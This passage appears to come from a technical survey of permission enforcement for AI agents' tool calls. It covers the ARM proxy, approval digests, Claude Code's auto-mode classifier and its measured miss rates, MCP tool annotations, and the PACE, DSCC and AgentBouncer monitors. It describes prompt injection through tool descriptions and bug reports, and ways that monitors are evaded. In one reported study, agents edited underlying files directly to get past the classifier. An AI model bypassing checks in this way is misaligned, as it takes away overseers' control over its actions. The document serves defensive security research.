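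ARM is a separate proxy that offers the agent the same tools as the servers behind it, checks each call, and forwards the approved ones. Because ARM runs in its own process, the agent can't change its rules or records from inside the agent's program. The enforcement code is about 910 lines of Python, which is much closer to Anderson's requirement of a small, verifiable mechanism than the operating system he criticised was, although verifying ARM also requires trusting Python and the libraries it uses.

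Chinaei claims that ARM provides complete mediation because it is the only MCP proxy between the agent and the tools, with no other path. He later calls this "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". For the assumption to hold for the repository agent, the operator would have to ensure that the agent's program has no built-in tools that run without MCP, that the user cannot connect the housekeeping server directly, and that no program started by the shell can contact a tool server on its own. The operator can meet the last condition by letting only the proxy reach the servers and by keeping the servers' credentials in the proxy. ARM's tests consist of three attack scenarios that Chinaei constructed by hand, plus unit tests of the code. They compare two ways of tracking where data came from and don't address any of these conditions.

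| | Hook inside the framework | Separate proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Calls it receives | Those that go through the functions it replaces, including calls to local tools | Those that the agent's client sends through it |
| Information available | The call, and potentially the whole conversation | The call and earlier traffic, plus whatever the agent's host adds |
| Protection from the agent | Weak, because other code shares the process | Stronger, because it runs as a separate process |
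| Condition for complete coverage of calls | No code in the process can avoid or remove the hook | The agent has no other route to any tool |

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies the same idea and supplies the policy check that MCP lacks. Like ARM, it can decide only on calls that the operator routes to it. Microsoft's test of prompt instructions alone does not measure the toolkit's coverage.

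An operator can use both designs, with a hook for local tools and a proxy for remote ones. The two need to apply the same rules and share one count for any usage limit. If each enforced its own limit of 100 emails, the agent could send 200.

### Approving one exact call

When a monitor asks a person to approve a call, minutes may pass before the tool runs, and another hook, a retry or a bug could change the arguments meanwhile. If the dispatcher records only that the reviewer approved "the shell call", it may run a command that nobody has read.

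Dong and colleagues prevent this by tying the approval to a digest, a fingerprint like those in the log chain. The monitor applies the hash function SHA-256 to the complete call $c$ together with the set $A$ of argument fields that the person approved, and stores the result with the approval:

$$h_{\text{approved}} = \text{SHA-256}(c, A).$$

The dispatcher recomputes the digest from the call it is about to execute and proceeds only if the two digests match. Changing a single character of an argument produces a different digest, so the approval no longer applies. The monitor and the dispatcher must write out the call in exactly the same way, with the fields in a fixed order, because otherwise an unchanged call could produce a different digest.

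The order of editing, checking and approval also matters, because some monitors can remove a field or replace a value in a call as well as allow or refuse it. Dong and colleagues' monitor rechecks the call against the tool's schema after any such change, and lets only the final version reach the tool. A person who approved an earlier version would have approved a different call from the one that runs.

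A digest covers only the text of the call. Suppose a reviewer reads `fix.py`, finds it harmless and approves `run_shell` with `python fix.py`. If the agent then edits the script, the command and its digest stay the same, but the effect changes. The dispatcher could include a digest of the script in the approval, but it would have to do the same for every file the script reads or imports. A tool on a server can also change after approval while its name and arguments stay the same.

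The evidence for this monitor is still limited. Dong and colleagues ran it on 12 synthetic sessions with a local stand-in for the destination. It blocked all 12 calls that copied a protected profile. In a second test, it blocked nine calls with a prohibited value and let through three with a permitted one. The researchers describe this as a check of the mechanism and report no trial with a live agent.

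### When a model requests several calls at once

A model can put several tool calls into one reply. Running them in parallel saves time but can undermine the checks. Two simultaneous requests may together exceed a budget, as in the web-testing contract, or one call may rewrite `fix.py` while another runs it, so the result depends on which finishes first.

Yu (2026), in *Metis*, presents an agent host that decides on permission and order together. Built-in tools, plugins and MCP tools all go through one registry and one permission gate. If some calls in a reply need a person's approval, Metis settles all of those questions before any call takes effect. Let $Q$ be the calls that need an answer and $P$ the calls that the gate eventually admits. Then

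$$\max_{u \in Q} t_{\text{decision}}(u) \;\le\; \min_{v \in P} t_{\text{start}}(v).$$

The reviewer can therefore consider all the questions before anything changes. Without this rule, the first call might already have deleted a directory by the time the reviewer reads the third question and realises what the agent is trying to do.

Metis then assigns each admitted call to one of four classes. Safe calls, such as reading a file, run in parallel. Queue calls run one after another but may overlap with Safe ones. Exclusive calls wait until the earlier calls have finished and then run alone. Background calls return a confirmation immediately and keep running. Yu compared Metis with a version that ran everything in sequence, timing both on a file read, a repository status check, two local web requests and a file write. Over 30 paired runs, the median time was 14.1 milliseconds with Metis and 26.0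 with the sequential version, and Metis was faster in every pair. The web requests included a built-in delay that parallel execution can hide, so the ratio would be different for other work. Still, the experiment shows that an operator can keep conflicting calls apart without running every call in sequence.

The classes depend on what each tool declares about itself. If `tidy_repo` declared itself Safe but wrote files, Metis would run it alongside calls it could interfere with. MCP's annotations have the same weakness. Metis also can't undo changes, so when a tool in one of Yu's fault tests failed after writing part of its output, the partial change remained.

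Yu calls coverage "path-dependent" because the same effect may be available through a file tool, a shell command or a remote service. To test the gate across different routes, Yu gave it one permitted and one forbidden change through each of five: the built-in file tool, the shell, an alias, an MCP tool, and an MCP tool loaded by a plugin. All ten decisions were correct. Yu checked only the gate's decisions and did not run the tools, so the test shows that the gate treats these routes consistently but does not rule out the tools having another way to make the change.

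### What a call tells the monitor

The main advantage of checking at the dispatcher is that the monitor has access to the tool's name and arguments, which show what the action means. At the operating system level, an email and a web search may both appear as encrypted traffic to a permitted address. At the dispatcher, the email is a call to `send_email` with a recipient and a body, and the search is a call to `search` with a query. A rule can therefore refer to the recipient, the amount of a payment or the customer's account number.

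Dong and colleagues showed why this detail matters by asking models to draft a product offer from an invented customer profile with an age, gender, income bracket and occupation. The model was allowed to read the profile, but not to put those four values into the call. A memo in the prompt claimed, with varying insistence, that the call required them. In 60 of 120 sessions across five models, the call contained at least one of the values. The prompt restricted the use of personal data in some way in 90 of the sessions, and 40 of those still leaked. The strictest wording lowered the rate to 8 of 30 sessions.

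A permission for the tool as a whole can't prevent this, because the tool and the task are both legitimate. The problem is which value goes into which field for which purpose. Their monitor can make that distinction, for example by allowing a customer's occupation in a support request but refusing it in a marketing one. It can also follow a value through a registered conversion. If an income of $175,000 puts a customer in the "premium" tier, the monitor can block the word "premium" in a marketing call even though the income doesn't appear. It can't recognise a free paraphrase of the same information.

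The dispatcher can check a call before the tool starts, but it can't check what the tool does while running. Of the five routes to `ci/deploy.yml`, a dispatcher check reliably closes only `write_file` and the unregistered `set_option`. An operator can make that check cover more by replacing the shell with narrow tools, or can add a second check on the system calls the tool makes.

A gateway that checks only tool calls also ignores other messages in the protocol. An MCP client can read resources, which are documents or other data that a server offers. Requesting a resource sends information to the server, and the resource's contents enter the model's input just as a tool's result does. The client also fetches lists of tools, and the descriptions in them influence which call the model makes next. Chinaei gives tool descriptions the lowest level of trust in ARM, below the output of an untrusted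 tool, because a malicious server can put any text in them. ARM records a digest of each tool's argument schema at first use and blocks later calls if the schema has changed, but the digest doesn't cover the prose description. To cover all messages at the gateway, an operator has to write a rule for each message type and block any type without one.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code offers the best public evidence on how much such a check covers in practice. In manual mode, it asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In auto mode, a language model acts as a classifier and makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

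1. Claude Code allows reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything, along with whatever the user's own rules permit. It drops rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as a blanket permission for Python, because the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.
2. It allows file edits inside the project directory without consulting the classifier. This avoids a delay on routine edits, and the user can review them later through version control.
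3. The classifier decides on everything else, including shell commands, web requests, external tools and file operations outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so the agent can't persuade it with a plausible excuse and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. If the agent writes `fix.py` and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text was part of an earlier call, but the text of a script that was already in the repository doesn't appear in those calls.

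Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and Anthropic counts these blocks as false positives. The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For example, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the history of a branch.

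Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode in April 2026 (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). They wrote 128 prompts for server administration and similar tasks. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but left open which targets the agent could touch, how much damage an action might do, or how risky it was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 36.8 percent were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never received, and it evaluated the other 160.

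Auto mode let through 81.0 percent of the unsafe actions overall. Among the actions that the classifier evaluated, it missed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. The overall rate was highest, at 92.9 percent, in tasks to clean up leftover files and records. When the expected command-line program was unavailable, agents often bypassed the classifier by editing the underlying files directly, which had the same effect. They did this to finish the job, without any attacker involved.

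Arithmetic on these rates separates failures of coverage from wrong decisions. Let $e$ be the share of unsafe actions that the classifier evaluates, and $m$ the share of those that it misses. Unsafe actions outside its scope all go through, so

$$\text{missed overall} = (1-e) + e\,m.$$

An overall rate of 0.810 and $m = 0.703$ give $e = 0.190/0.297 \approx 0.64$, so the classifier evaluated about 64 percent of the unsafe actions. A perfect classifier ($m = 0$) with the same scope would still have missed the other 36 percent.

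The same calculation shows that coverage was the smaller problem in this test. Of the 81 percentage points, about 36 come from actions the classifier never received and 45 from its wrong decisions. If Anthropic had sent every file edit to the same classifier, and the classifier had judged them as badly as it judged other actions, auto mode would still have missed about 70 percent. These figures are approximate because the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall rate runs from 73.8 to 87.4 percent.

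Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and they attribute the difference between their 81 percent and Anthropic's 17 percent to the workload, not to a contradiction. The 81 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. The finding about scope generalizes better because it follows from a design rule that applies to any task, although the share of unsafe actions that are file edits will vary.

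### The classifier compared with a person

Auto mode replaces a person who may not be paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. To find out how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. In each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. They rejected about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

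The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers on a real project may be more careful. Still, the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and may have used the two modes for different work, and because a language model graded the harm. Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the outcome of both studies.

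Neither comparison measures coverage. Every dangerous command in the experiment appeared in a permission prompt, so it always reached the person or the classifier. The study therefore compares $m$ between people and the classifier on obviously dangerous commands, and does not measure $e$. Its results are compatible with those of Ji and colleagues, who used ambiguous actions and included edits that the classifier never received.

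Manual approval also misses some calls, because users switch off the prompts. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips almost all permission prompts. For these users, auto mode may check more calls than the manual approval it replaces. But Anthropic described the switch to auto mode as "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

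### Whether the scope has changed

Later sources indicate that auto mode still leaves the gap for file edits, although the August announcement says that the mode "routes each tool call through a classifier". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in a copy from September 2026, distinguishes actions that the classifier reviews from actions that skip it. *Shall We Approve?*, from October, found that file operations that Claude Code already allowed inside the working directory skipped the classifier in version 2.1.288.

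More people now depend on this rule than in April. Anthropic says that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen another setting. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, automated runs without a user interface and agents built with Anthropic's development kit still start in manual mode.

An operator can close part of the gap with deny rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, these rules apply in every mode, and auto mode never automatically approves writes to certain protected paths. A deny rule for edits to `ci/deploy.yml` would therefore block an edit by the file tool even though the classifier never receives it. The rule wouldn't stop a build script from rewriting the file after Claude Code has allowed `make test`.

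## Granting permissions to tools that appear or change during a run

Operators usually write permission rules for tools they already know about. When the user connects the housekeeping server halfway through the session, the repository agent gains `set_option` and `tidy_repo`, and no rule mentions either. The permission system has to determine what the new tools may do. It also has to detect whether a tool's behavior has changed since someone approved it.

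### From announcement to first call

MCP's current revision dates from 28 July 2026. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), it removed the handshake that used to open each session. A new tool now reaches the agent in these steps:

1. The client may send `server/discover` to find out what the server supports, but it can skip this.
2. The client sends `tools/list`. The server returns the tools' definitions and a field called `ttlMs`, which states for how many milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh.
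3. The host puts the names, descriptions and argument schemas into the model's input.
4. The model emits a call to `set_option`, and the dispatcher has to decide on it.

The server's text reaches the model in step 3, before there is any call to check. If the description of `tidy_repo` contains an instruction to read the deployment token first, the agent may do so even if the dispatcher blocks every call to `tidy_repo`. The first permission decision is whether the definition may enter the model's input. Microsoft's toolkit scans definitions at this point for hidden instructions and for names that imitate those of known tools. A stricter operator can withhold every definition until someone has approved the server.

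A user in the thread *MCP* on the forum of Cursor, a code editor, lists three reasons why tools may appear during a run. A server may offer only a discovery tool until the user or the agent asks for more, it may add tools after a login, or it may select tools to suit the type of project. The thread concerns a client that did not respond to notices of such changes, so the model never received the new tools.

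An ignored notice is worse for permissions, because the host may keep applying an old decision to a changed tool. Under the current revision, a client gets these notices only if it opens a subscription and asks for them. Otherwise, it may rely on its stored copy of the tool list for as long as `ttlMs` permits, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate. The host could then show the user an outdated description of `tidy_repo` while the server runs newer code. The server chooses `ttlMs` and decides whether to send a notice, so neither protects against a dishonest server. A host can fetch the list again before asking anyone to approve a tool.

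### What annotations can and cannot settle

A definition may include four annotations about the tool's behaviour, each with a default that applies if the author leaves it out.

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat a call with the same arguments? | No |
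| `openWorldHint` | Does it interact with outside parties? | Yes |

A tool without annotations therefore counts as potentially destructive and in contact with the outside world. In their March post, the Model Context Protocol maintainers report that many servers omit annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. The changelog for the July revision lists no changes to annotations.

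When the first proposal for annotations was under review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. However, a host can safely act on a hint from any server if it calls for more caution. For example, the host loses little by asking the user before it runs a `tidy_repo` tool that the server has marked destructive. But if the host skips that question because the server marked the tool read-only, the server has in effect granted itself permission.

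The maintainers also found that most clients treat every installed server as trusted, so a user who installs the housekeeping server to tidy some files may also have accepted its annotations. The maintainers advise server authors to set the hints accurately but tell client developers to base safety guarantees on deterministic controls, such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

### What a permission attaches to

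Suppose the user approved `tidy_repo` on Monday, when it sorted import statements under `src/` and its description matched that behavior. On Tuesday, the server's owner could add an instruction to the description for the model to copy the deployment token into a source file before each call. Or the owner could change only the code, so that the tool also rewrites `ci/deploy.yml`. Whether Monday's permission still applies depends on what the host attached it to.

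| Permission attached to | After the new description | After the new code |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's name | Still applies | Still applies |
| The server's identity and the tool's name | Still applies | Still applies |
| The version the server reports | Lapses only if the server reports a new version | Lapses only if the server reports a new version |
| A hash of the definition | Lapses | Still applies |
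| A hash of the code | Lapses if the hashed files include the description | Lapses |

A permission attached only to the tool name `tidy_repo` also covers any tool with that name on another server. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol makes such rules easy to write. Each HTTP request must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can allow or block the call without parsing the request's body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the header contains neither the arguments nor any proof of what the tool does.

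Tying a permission to the server's identity prevents another server from inheriting it, if the host verifies that identity. Under the current revision, servers should identify themselves in every result, but an impostor can copy that field. A host can instead rely on the address it connects to and that address's certificate, or on the file it starts if the server runs locally. Verifying the identity doesn't help if the rightful owner changes the tool, or if an attacker takes over the owner's account. A version number doesn't help either, because the server reports it and can leave it unchanged.

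A hash of the definition detects any change to the text the model reads. The host computes

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{server},\ \text{name},\ \text{description},\ \text{schema},\ \text{annotations})$$

at approval and again whenever it fetches the list, and suspends the permission if the two values differ. All five fields matter. Chinaei's ARM, which hashes only the argument schema, would miss Tuesday's new description. The drawback is that a corrected spelling mistake also suspends the permission, and people who have to approve many harmless edits may stop reading them.

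The hash $h$ covers only the tool's definition, so the owner of a remote server can replace all the code behind `tidy_repo` without changing $h$. For a local server, the host can also hash the program's files and refuse to start a changed version, but the program may still download more code or follow instructions from elsewhere after it starts. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, which would extend this file check to other people's machines.

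### Four ways to decide on an unfamiliar tool

The simplest option is to refuse every call to a tool that no rule covers, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. This blocks `set_option`, but it also blocks every useful new tool until someone writes a rule for it.

Restricting a model to a list of permitted tools can make it refuse more often, and the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. Li and colleagues tested this defence, along with other simple ones, in their evaluation of PACE. They used MCPTox, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of real MCP servers. With gpt-5.6-luna, the list cut the success rate of the worst group of attacks from 86.9 to 16.3 percent, but refusals rose from 28.0 to 55.8 percent. With Qwen-3.8-27B, refusals rose only from 0.2 to 2.5 percent.

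A filter that chooses the permitted tools at the start did far worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks in changing environments. Agents' task completion rate fell from 63–75 percent to 8–9 percent, depending on the model. These figures are for one automatic filter, and an operator who knows the work might choose better. Still, the drop is a reason not to fix the tool list before the agent has found out what the task requires.

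A second option is to put each new tool into a class with fixed rights. The operator could let unfamiliar tools read and write only under `src/`. A legitimate `tidy_repo` would then work immediately, but a tool that needs more access, such as one that downloads a library, would not. GitHub's MCP server offers a simple version, a read-only mode that about 17 percent of users enable, according to the protocol's maintainers. Classes work only if something enforces the rights. A host can confine a local tool to `src/`, but it can't limit what a remote server does with its own credentials.

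The host can also judge each call by its provenance, a record of which sources its data came from. It might block a call that changes settings if any argument came from a web page or a bug report. The host doesn't need to assess the tool beforehand, but this check blocks a lot of ordinary work because agents constantly act on things they have read. If the user asks for the library version that a bug report recommends, the version number comes from an untrusted source. When Li and colleagues ran PACE with only its provenance check, the agent completed 13.6 percent of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 76.8 percent without any defence. With only the provenance check, it completed none of the tasks they used from AgentDyn. Provenance also can't help the host judge a call to `tidy_repo`, which has no arguments.

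Finally, the host can ask a person. MCP's March 2025 revision, in a copy from Glama (2025), required hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and stated that users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. For an unfamiliar tool, users rely mainly on a description written by the tool's own author. The run stops until the user answers, and an unattended run can't continue at all. The protocol's maintainers report that developers of autonomous agents regard such prompts as friction and rely on sandboxes instead. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so stopping to ask may not add much safety.

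An operator can combine these options by starting a new tool in a narrow permission class, refusing calls that exceed it, and asking a person only when someone wants to widen the class. The person then makes one decision about a specific right instead of reviewing every call.

### How PACE decides on a call

PACE combines default refusal and provenance with a check of what the user asked for. It decides on each call immediately before the call runs because, as Li and colleagues argue, a review at installation can't always distinguish a safe tool from a leaking one. Suppose the user asks the repository agent to update a library, and a bug report contains a planted instruction to change the deployment command. The model calls `set_option` with the key `deploy.command` and a value from the report. PACE processes this call in four phases.

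**Propose.** The host freezes the call by storing each argument's value, or a reference to a particular version of a file, so that nothing can change it during the check. It then adds the call to a graph that tracks where data comes from and where it goes. If an argument matches a value that an earlier call returned, such as a field of the bug report, the host links the two in the graph. It also links the call to its effect. Next, the host expands the call into effect atoms, each of which names an operation, its target, how long the change persists, and the arguments that determine it. Here the atom is a lasting change to `deploy.command`. Separately, PACE translates the user's request into capabilities, which are permissions limited by purpose, target, arguments, budget and expiry. It derives them only from the authenticated request, so planted text can't create or widen a capability.

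**Cut and certify.** PACE runs two checks on the frozen call. The path check looks for a route through the graph from protected data (such as credentials) or untrusted data to an unsafe effect. If it finds one, it computes the cheapest way to cut it. PACE can't change past calls, so it can cut only edges that belong to the current one. Let $e_T$ be the edge from the call to its effect, $A^*$ the edges from arguments that protected or untrusted data can reach, and $\kappa$ the declared cost of cutting. If $A^*$ is not empty, the cost of the best cut is

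$$\min\{\kappa(e_T),\ \kappa(A^*)\}.$$

Cutting $e_T$ blocks the call, while cutting $A^*$ neutralises the arguments, for instance by replacing a value with a blank. Neutralising them is acceptable only if the blank reveals nothing about the original value and the call would have happened whatever the argument was. Nobody can usually guarantee the second condition for calls that a model chose, so PACE mostly blocks instead.

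The effect check tests nine conditions, including whether a capability covers each effect atom, whether the call stays within budget, and whether the authority is still current. The request to update a library provides no capability for the deployment command, so the check fails. PACE also refuses any call whose operation or arguments have no schema, including calls to tools that nobody has described to it.

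**Enforce.** Before the tool runs, the host confirms that the state behind its decision is still current, then carries the decision out. It can allow the call, block it, run it as a rehearsal that saves nothing, or restrict it, for example by rewriting an argument or making a file read-only. A counter called the policy epoch advances whenever anyone changes a schema, an effect rule, a capability or the code that connects PACE to a tool, and PACE cancels any decision from an earlier epoch. For example, if the housekeeping server is updated and the operator registers a new schema between the check and the call, PACE cancels the old approval. A silent change to the server's code doesn't advance the counter.

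When it finalises a call, PACE records whether the call ran, what it changed and what it returned. It adds any new values and their origins to the graph for use in the next call. If the host sent a call but received no reply, PACE records the outcome as unknown because the call may still have taken effect.

### PACE's results

Li and colleagues' full guarantee applies to a certified version of PACE, but they tested a more permissive one. In the tested version, the effect check can restore a call that the path check blocked, and some repaired calls run without another check. The tests used eight benchmarks and three models: gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B.

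Of the defences compared, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 combinations of model and attack group, and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the worst attack group succeeded in 48 to 100 percent of cases without a defence and in 0 to 8.1 percent with PACE, depending on the model. On MCPTox, the range fell from 33–87 percent to 0–2.7 percent. Across the full benchmarks, PACE reduced the share of completed tasks by at most 2.9 percentage points. The 79 combinations exclude a measure that counts only a later stage of data theft. On that measure, 30.8 percent of attacks still succeeded with gpt-5.6-luna.

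The researchers also let an attacker revise its text after each failure, with up to 50 attempts per target. The attacker succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defence and on none with PACE, so its true success rate against PACE is plausibly below about 11 percent. However, the researchers chose only targets that the user's request did not authorise. In their audit of 629 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, the authority check rejected 375. In the other 40 percent, the user's request already covered the attacker's action, and this experiment did not test PACE on such cases.

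To find out which parts matter, they switched each on and off in 1,167 cases with the Qwen model. Besides the two checks, they tested boundary adaptation, which they credit with preventing indiscriminate refusals. All figures are percentages.

| Active parts | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | MCPTox: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
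| None | 37.4 | 76.8 | 25.0 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Path check | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 78.4 |
| Effect check | 0.0 | 64.6 | 1.7 | 36.7 | 99.3 |
| Effect check and adaptation | 0.0 | 66.2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 1.6 |
| All three | 0.0 | 67.2 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 2.3 |

Most of PACE's usefulness seems to come from the effect check. On AgentDyn, the path check marked 5,842 of 6,647 calls for blocking, and agents could complete tasks only because the effect check allowed many of those calls anyway. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the full combination to be more secure than some of its reduced versions. The user's request therefore seems to be a better basis for permission than the origin of the arguments. PACE can also reduce task completion by much more than the headline figure. In this sample, it halved the share of AgentDyn tasks that agents completed. Li and colleagues do not report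 how much delay PACE adds.

PACE still needs someone to write a schema of an unfamiliar tool's effects. The researchers wrote the schemas for their benchmarks before the final runs. If the schema for `tidy_repo` lists only writes under `src/`, and the server also pushes a change to the repository's host, PACE won't detect the push, because its guarantees don't cover secondary calls inside a tool.

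### When two permitted tools do a forbidden thing

Even if a host describes every tool correctly, two permitted tools can cause harm by together doing what the operator forbids. For example, an operator may let an agent read internal documents and send web requests, but forbid it to send those documents to the web. The protocol's maintainers cite an attack that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit checked calls one at a time and didn't yet detect harmful sequences of permitted calls.

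Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities required more than one tool. Their own system, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), gives each tool a policy with six parts:

- the highest classification of data it handles, which is Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted
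- whether its data must stay inside the organisation
- whether it sends data out
- the network zones where it may run
- how long a session may last
- settings for individual security controls, each at allow, restrict or deny.

At the start of a session, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent has asked for. With $C_i$ as the classification of tool $i$, $C_0$ that of the input data, $\phi_i = 1$ if the tool's data must stay inside, $Z_i$ its permitted zones and $\tau_i$ its time limit, the session gets

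$$C=\max(C_0,\max_i C_i),\quad \phi=\max_i\phi_i,\quad Z=\bigcap_i Z_i,\quad \tau=\min_i\tau_i.$$

For each security control, the strictest setting applies. DSCC rejects a set of tools if any of them sends data out when $\phi = 1$ or when $C$ is Confidential or higher. It also rejects the set if the tools have no zone in common, or if their data flow violates a control whose setting is deny. In the default clearance mode, every tool must also have a classification at least as high as $C$. Taint mode drops this condition.

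Adding a tool can't loosen the existing limits, since each operation takes a maximum, a minimum or an intersection. If the housekeeping server connects mid-session, a host could therefore repeat the calculation with the new tools included. The calculation has to cover the whole set because checking tools in pairs can miss a conflict. For example, three tools with zones $\{A,B\}$, $\{B,C\}$ and $\{A,C\}$ are compatible in pairs, but no zone permits all three.

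The researchers applied DSCC to every combination in a catalogue of 32 tools, 22 of which mirror those of a production coding agent. The tools share 16 policies.

| Combinations | Number | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| Triples of policies | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |
| Pairs of tools | 992 | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Triples of tools | 4,960 | 90.7% | 47.4% |

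These percentages mostly reflect how the researchers labelled the tools. In clearance mode, 91 of the 95 blocked pairs of policies failed simply because their classifications differed. The percentages don't measure how many attacks were stopped or how much real work was blocked, because nobody knows how often agents need each combination.

Still, the approach can be restrictive. The catalogue classifies the file reader as Confidential and the web client as an outbound tool, so both modes reject any session that contains the two. A coding agent couldn't read a source file and look up a library's documentation in the same session. Schneider and colleagues consider this acceptable because an operator can correct a policy that blocks too much but can't undo a leak. They suggest splitting long workflows into smaller ones, which preserves the protection only if a file written in a Confidential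 session keeps that label when the next session reads it.

DSCC's second phase works while the agent runs. It looks up the classification of each file or record the agent accesses and keeps track of the highest so far, along with any ban on sending data out. During the session, this classification can't go down and a ban can't be lifted. DSCC checks each call before it runs and ends the session if the call would violate a ban. This extends Fred Schneider's monitor that forbids sending after reading, by tracking levels of sensitivity instead of only whether a read has happened. Unlike PACE's path check, DSCC doesn't have to detect the secret in the outgoing message, so a paraphrase can't evade it, but it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the secret.

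The paper demonstrates this phase in only three scenarios. In one, an agent queries salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and DSCC ends the session. According to the catalogue's labels, however, the first phase would have rejected all three sessions before they began, because each combines a tool for non-public data with an outbound tool. The scenarios therefore illustrate the runtime rules without showing how the two phases work together.

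Both phases also rely on each tool's declared direction of flow. The catalogue labels the shell as internal, although a command such as `curl` can send a file to any host the machine can reach. In taint mode, an agent could therefore read a Confidential file and send it out through `run_shell` without triggering any rule about outbound tools. The label is accurate only if a layer beneath the dispatcher blocks network access for the programs the shell runs.

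## Checking system calls while a tool runs

A program must make a system call to the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or contact a server. For example, it uses `openat` to open a file and `connect` to reach a network address. When the repository agent calls `run_shell` with `make test`, the dispatcher receives one call, but the kernel receives a request for every file, process and connection that the command's programs use. A monitor that checks system calls can therefore stop the build script's write to `ci/deploy.yml`.

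### One interface for every local program

Every local way of changing `ci/deploy.yml` involves a system call. The file tool, the script `fix.py` and a housekeeping server on the same machine would all typically open the file for writing. The command `sed -i` usually writes a temporary file and renames it over the original, so the monitor has to check renaming as well as opening. The tool's language, age and lack of source code make no difference. Garfinkel (2003), who helped build a system call monitor called Janus, writes in *Traps and Pitfalls* that the system call interface is attractive because virtually all of a program's interactions with files and the network pass through it.

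Some early monitors replaced the library functions that programs normally use to make system calls. In *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, Jain and Sekar (2000) judged this approach unsuitable for security because a program can bypass those functions and make the system call directly with a machine instruction.

A system call monitor covers only the processes that run under it. On Linux, a process inherits the restrictions of the process that started it, so restrictions on the shell also apply to everything it launches. If the user starts a housekeeping server separately, the operator has to place it under the monitor too.

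### What a system call leaves out

The kernel receives a system call without the reason for it. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) gives the example of `~/.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when the user opens a shell. An agent asked to add a directory to the shell's search path has to append a line to this file. If the user asks for a change to a README, the same write serves no purpose and may plant an attacker's command, but the kernel receives an identical request to open the file in both cases.

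System calls show even less about what a tool is doing over the network. Installing a package and uploading a stolen password both appear to the kernel as a connection to some address on port 443, and encryption usually hides the data exchanged.

Tools also make far too many system calls for a person to review. In Joos and Pradel's tests, each programming task led to 28,167 decisions on average.

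### How AgentBouncer decides on a request

AgentBouncer is Joos and Pradel's monitor for software engineering agents. It restores some of the missing context by giving a language model the user's task and the current tool call along with the requested action.

AgentBouncer relies on seccomp, a Linux feature that lets a process install a filter which the kernel runs on system calls. AgentBouncer's filter makes the kernel pause calls that concern files, program execution, networking or other processes, and pass them to a separate AgentBouncer process. AgentBouncer then describes each action as an access request with three parts: an operation, a resource and, for files, a mode (read or write). For example, a program that discards its output makes the request `open`, `/dev/null`, write.

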